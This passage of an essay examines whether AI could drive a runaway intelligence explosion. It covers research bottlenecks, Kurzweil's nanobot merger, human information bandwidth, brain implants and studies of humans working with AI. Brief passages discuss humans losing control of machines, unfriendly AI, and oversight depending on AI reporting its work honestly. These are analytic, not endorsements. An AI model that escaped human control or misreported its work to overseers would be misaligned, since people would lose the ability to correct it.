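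Running experiments side by side also saves time. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated with the rest, so doubling the number of volunteers roughly halves the wait. But a larger trial cannot reveal in one year a side effect that takes two years to appear. More and better thinking would also help researchers choose which experiments to run and waste less time on hopeless ones.

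People can also avoid a bottleneck by switching to a method without the slow step, as photographers did when they replaced film with digital cameras. Automation can remove a bottleneck too, and the incentive is strong because the slowest step becomes the most valuable one to improve once everything else is fast. Robots that prepare samples and run tests around the clock would move laboratory work from the slow part of Amdahl's formula to the fast part. These are good reasons not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but removing one takes time, and the incentive does not guarantee that a solution exists.

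AI research may have the weakest bottlenecks, because most of its experiments run on computers. A better algorithm can be copied to every machine within hours, without new factories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence mixed but finds it plausible that research on software brings high enough returns for hyperbolic growth. In the idea equation, this happens only if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice the work of the one before. But researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and large training runs take months. With a thousand times as many ideas and the same number of chips, most ideas would have to wait to be tested.

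The same paper cites a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of twelve arguments for and against explosive growth, by which they meant AI making the economy grow roughly ten times faster. They gave this even odds of happening by the end of the century and stressed how uncertain they were. Those odds are much higher than Thorstad's extraordinary claim deserves, but they are for a much more modest event.

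### What AI had done to output by 2026

Software is the best place to look for these effects, because AI tools spread through it early and programmers leave detailed records. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published by MIT Sloan in September 2026, describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and their co-author Yang. In the study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

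Amdahl's formula offers one explanation. Writing code 2.8 times as fast would raise releases only 1.3-fold if writing code made up a little over a third of the work of a release and the rest had not sped up at all. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8-fold figure, an increase of 180 per cent, is the top of the range. The added code may also be less useful than the old, and some of it may belong to projects that were not yet finished. Downloads are a harder test, because users have limited time for new software, however much programmers produce.

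People's impressions of their own speed are a poor substitute for such counts. In early 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial was small, and the tools are now well out of date. A follow-up in February 2026 suggested that AI sped programmers up. By then many programmers did not want to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help, so the comparison probably understated the gain.

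Anthropic has published the most direct figures on AI's role in its own improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate warrants caution. Despite this increase, Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

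These two findings are compatible. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, the whole would go only about a third faster:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Claude also helps with some of the other 74 per cent, so the true gain could be larger, but doubling the speed of research would still require much more. If work led by Claude were the only source of the gain, its share would have to reach at least 50 per cent for research to go twice as fast, and 90 per cent for it to go ten times as fast. The share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, though the company probably handed over the easiest work first. For a loop in which each improvement leads to the next, the machines would need a high share of the work and would also have to make themselves better researchers faster than the remaining problems became harder. The share of work led by Claude doesn't measure whether they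 are improving that quickly.

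## Would human and machine intelligence form one total?

We can add up the thinking capacity of all brains and computers even if they never interact, just as we can add the pulling power of the world's horses to that of its tractors. Kurzweil meant more than this sum, because he expected people to join their brains to machines, so that the growing part of the total would still belong to people. So far, people mostly direct machines from outside, through slow channels, and on some tasks their involvement already makes the machine's results worse.

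### Kurzweil's merger

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil proposed connecting human and machine intelligence with nanobots, robots no larger than blood cells. Billions of them would travel through the bloodstream into the brain's capillaries, its finest blood vessels, and stop beside neurons. Each nanobot could detect when a nearby neuron fired, make it fire, or keep it from firing. The nanobots would also communicate by radio, so a signal could jump from one neuron to a distant one or pass through artificial neurons on the way. People would swallow or inject the nanobots and could order them to leave.

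Kurzweil told Edge that he wanted a brain and a computer to connect in billions of places, not through "just one thin pipe". A person might then have a million times the hundred trillion connections of a natural brain. He expected nanobots that could make these connections by about 2030. He cited a Max Planck Institute experiment, in which scientists controlled a living leech from a computer, as evidence that electronics could exchange signals with neurons.

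Electronics can exchange signals with neurons, but as of late 2026 no robot exists that is small enough to do this from inside a capillary. Red blood cells already squeeze through the narrowest capillaries in single file, so a robot of that size would block the blood supply if it stopped beside a neuron. A smaller robot would have even less room for its computer, radio and power source.

Another of Kurzweil's reasons for calling machine intelligence human was that human civilization had produced it. That would be true even if nobody ever put nanobots in their body. But humans descend from earlier apes and don't run the world for the benefit of apes, and machines descended from human civilization might likewise have no loyalty to humans, or even interest in them.

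### Amplified people or separate machines

In 1993, Vinge described a more modest way of joining human and machine intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification. People would become superhuman by working with better computers and networks, and he thought this had already begun. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be much easier than building an artificial mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans.

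One of his suggestions was to let teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used computers, largely because they were better at managing their machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

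Vinge also described the alternative, in which machines improve separately and leave people behind. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". But he didn't regard people with amplified intelligence as clearly safer. They might form "a rather sinister elite" with instincts that evolved for deadly competition, whereas a machine built from scratch might be kinder.

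### The human share

Suppose that machines reach Kurzweil's figure for 2045, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. If human capacity is 1, its share of the total is then:

1 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000,000) = about one part in a billion

Humanity would make up about a billionth of the total, the same share that eight people make up of today's world population. If machine capacity doubled every year, it would add the equivalent of every human brain in about a twentieth of a second. Yudkowsky anticipated this in a passage that Hanson quoted in the 1998 debate, writing that humans would become "a vanishing quantity in the equation" ten years after computers matched them.

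Merging people with machines would not change the machines' share of the total. If everyone received an equal part of the machines, each person would have one natural brain and the equivalent of a billion artificial ones. The sum is the same whether the hardware is in people's capillaries or in a data centre. "Combined" therefore has to mean that people own the machines, that they control them, or that the machines have become part of who they are, because it can't describe a quantity.

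Ownership is the easiest of these to keep, since the law treats computers as property. But a small shareholder owns part of a company without deciding what it does. Control is harder to keep, and Kurzweil didn't expect unmodified humans to keep it. He wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control", and he called it an illusion that people could switch the machines off. He also expected the machines to need only a trivial part of their intellectual power to satisfy biological humans. The people in charge would have to be those who had merged with machines, so his claim depends on whether they would still be the same people.

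Kurzweil explored this with a thought experiment in which doctors replace a few of his neurons with electronic equivalents, then a few more, until none of the originals remain. His friends notice no change, and at every stage he feels like himself. Yet the result is the same as if the doctors had scanned his brain, built a copy and then destroyed the original, and he did not think he would survive that. He left the puzzle unsolved. A billionfold enlargement is a harder case still, because nearly everything in the mind would be an addition rather than a replacement for an old part.

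Vinge had a similar doubt. In the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, he compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. It seems odd to describe a child as merely an enhanced embryo, although we could.

Kurzweil later addressed whether people would remain human by defining humans as the species that goes beyond its limitations. Almost any successor would count as human under that definition, so it can't reassure someone who fears being replaced by one.

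### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that people who downloaded themselves into machines would probably not remain themselves, or even human. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to meeting Kurzweil in 1998. He also feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do enormous damage. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment.

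Kurzweil agreed with much of Joy's argument. When the two appeared together, he usually defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were a century away. But he rejected relinquishment. In his talk for Edge, he argued that no company, including Joy's, could stop improving its products and stay in business, and that the technology would come from thousands of small, sensible-looking steps. Stopping would also mean telling cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their cures. In 2005 he added that a ban would drive the work underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to defend against it.

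These are strong arguments that a general ban would be difficult and have serious drawbacks, but they don't show that it is safe to continue. Kurzweil's weakest answer concerned hostile AI. Asked what would protect people from it, he said "a yet more intelligent AI". Asked what would happen if that one were unfriendly too, he said that the more advanced civilization usually prevails and referred to a strategy in his book. If he is right about which side prevails, people who haven't merged with machines have reason to worry.

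### Ten bits a second

A person who wants to direct a machine has to get decisions into it, and people produce decisions slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which the journal *Neuron* published in 2025, estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A skilled typist writes 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit:

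2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

The figure is low even when finger speed is not the limit. In blindfold speedcubing, the player studies a Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it. A record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to memorize one of roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, or about 12 bits a second. The senses gather about a billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million times as much.

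The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. Angle, who runs the brain-implant company Paradromics, puts the limit at less than 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, but even that is tiny by a computer's standards. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised a more basic objection in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, arguing that the count leaves out the fast, unconscious control that keeps people on their feet. Their objection is a good reason not to call 10 bits a second the speed of the brain, but it matters less for directing machines, because a person wants to send them decisions, not corrections of balance.

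Now suppose that all eight billion people did nothing but give instructions to the world's AI chips:

8 × 10^9 people × 10 bits per second = 8 × 10^10 bits per second

8 × 10^22 operations per second ÷ 8 × 10^10 bits per second = 10^12 operations per bit

The chips of late 2026 would perform a trillion operations for every bit of instruction. At Kurzweil's 10^35 operations a second, the figure would be more than a trillion trillion. The machines would have to determine almost every detail themselves.

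People could still be in control, because a single bit can matter a great deal. A judge needs only one to free a prisoner, but must also understand the case, and people take in information slowly too. Zheng and Meister estimate that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second. Human control of a very large amount of machine thinking would therefore depend on whether machines could summarize their work honestly enough for people to judge it.

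### Brain implants in 2026

Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, wants a direct link to computers because he finds speaking and writing too slow. Scientific American suggested that he would probably be disappointed if he succeeded, because thinking would remain slow.

Brain implants have not yet reached the speed of ordinary speech, which is about 160 words a minute. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and the company had about twenty trial participants by early 2026. Neuralink reports that its first user reached 8 bits a second when moving a cursor, while its engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. In 2023, researchers at Stanford translated a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute. That is about 5 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method, without correcting for the quarter of the words that the system got wrong. A later implant at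 the University of California, Davis, got 97 per cent of words right but was slower.

The company Synchron has come closest to Kurzweil's route through the blood. Its surgeons push a small mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein until it lies next to the part of the brain that controls movement. The patient can use it to select items on a screen. Devices that stay outside the skull do worse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second for people using a headband and about 5 or 6 for people using a mouse.

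Brain implants can change the lives of people who cannot move or speak, but none lets a healthy person think with extra hardware. In 1993 Vinge wrote that a link of 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims. The best implants now carry roughly 10 bits a second.

Adding electrodes to a brain implant may help less than expected. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes the signals that an implant records, the information that a computer can extract from them, and what the person wants to express. For example, a decoder might transmit a word that someone considered and then rejected, which would raise the data rate even though the person would not have said it. Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second when it worked out from sheep's brain signals which sounds it had played to them, but the sheep were not trying to communicate anything.

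Jiang is also sceptical about loading skills into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on a particular pair of hands and years of correcting their mistakes, so another person's brain could not simply take over the pattern. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could add facts. He admits that all the measurements of human speed come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they might miss a faster stream of thought.

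Kurzweil could reply that his nanobots were supposed to enlarge the part of the brain that does the thinking, and that no one has tested this. But Zheng and Meister can't explain why the brain needs billions of neurons to produce such a slow stream of decisions. Until someone can, there is little reason to assume that adding billions of artificial neurons would speed it up.

### People and AI on the same task

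People can work with machines without an implant. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of such teamwork in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

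Two of the experiments show how this happens. The figures are the percentages of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were better than the AI could tell when to ignore it, but those who were worse sometimes overruled it when it was right. The same pattern appeared across the whole analysis, with gains where people were stronger and losses where the AI was stronger. If this pattern holds, people will worsen the results on more and more tasks as AI improves.

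The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used systems that are now obsolete. In most, a person made a decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only about a tenth involved creating something, such as a text or an image. Combinations of people and AI seemed to do better in those experiments, but there were too few results to be sure.

Newer studies with language models found similar results. In a 2025 trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, but no higher than GPT-4 alone. In another 2025 study, 776 employees of Procter & Gamble worked on ideas for new products. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and two people with AI did only slightly better on average than one person with AI. The study didn't test AI alone, so it can't show what the people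 contributed.

A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* found a much larger loss. About 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical problems and tried to work out what might be wrong. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. They often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. The models were already old when the study appeared, and a newer one might be better at prompting users for details. But in this study, people working with a capable model did much worse than the model alone because information was lost between them.

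### Minds that had already combined

People have long had ways to combine their minds. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan gave the example of companies, which he considered already superhuman. Such organizations form for a purpose and dissolve when it has passed. The American economy became a huge war machine in the 1940s and then returned to civilian work, and part of it later organized to send people to the Moon. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this kind of Singularity happened centuries ago.

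Sullivan therefore thought that direct links between brains would transform individual lives but change little above the level of the individual. Firms would spend less on training and could find exactly the thinker they needed. Employees might be more honest because they would have less self-interest, but they would still cooperate much as people in firms already do. He also doubted that linked minds would be wiser, because people contradict themselves and say the wrong word even though the parts of a single brain have excellent connections.

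Sullivan's firms show that minds can combine without merging or exchanging much information. A price is only a few digits long, but a rise in the price of oil can lead millions of people to use less of it. In this sense, people and computers already form a combined system that can do things neither could do alone.

Machines would change the firm because they can copy what they have learned, which employees cannot. A person passing on 10 bits a second would need almost nine thousand years to transmit the 350 billion bytes of weights in GPT-3, while a connection carrying 100 billion bits a second could do it in 28 seconds. Once a firm had trained one machine worker, it could have a million copies the same day.

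The second change matters more for control. Firms have always needed people to do the thinking, and those people could refuse an order, go on strike or leave. This has helped keep superhuman organizations tied to human purposes, though not always good ones. If machines did all the work, firms could keep using the same money and contracts without needing the consent of anyone below the owners. Owners who could not follow what their firms were doing would also have little control over them.
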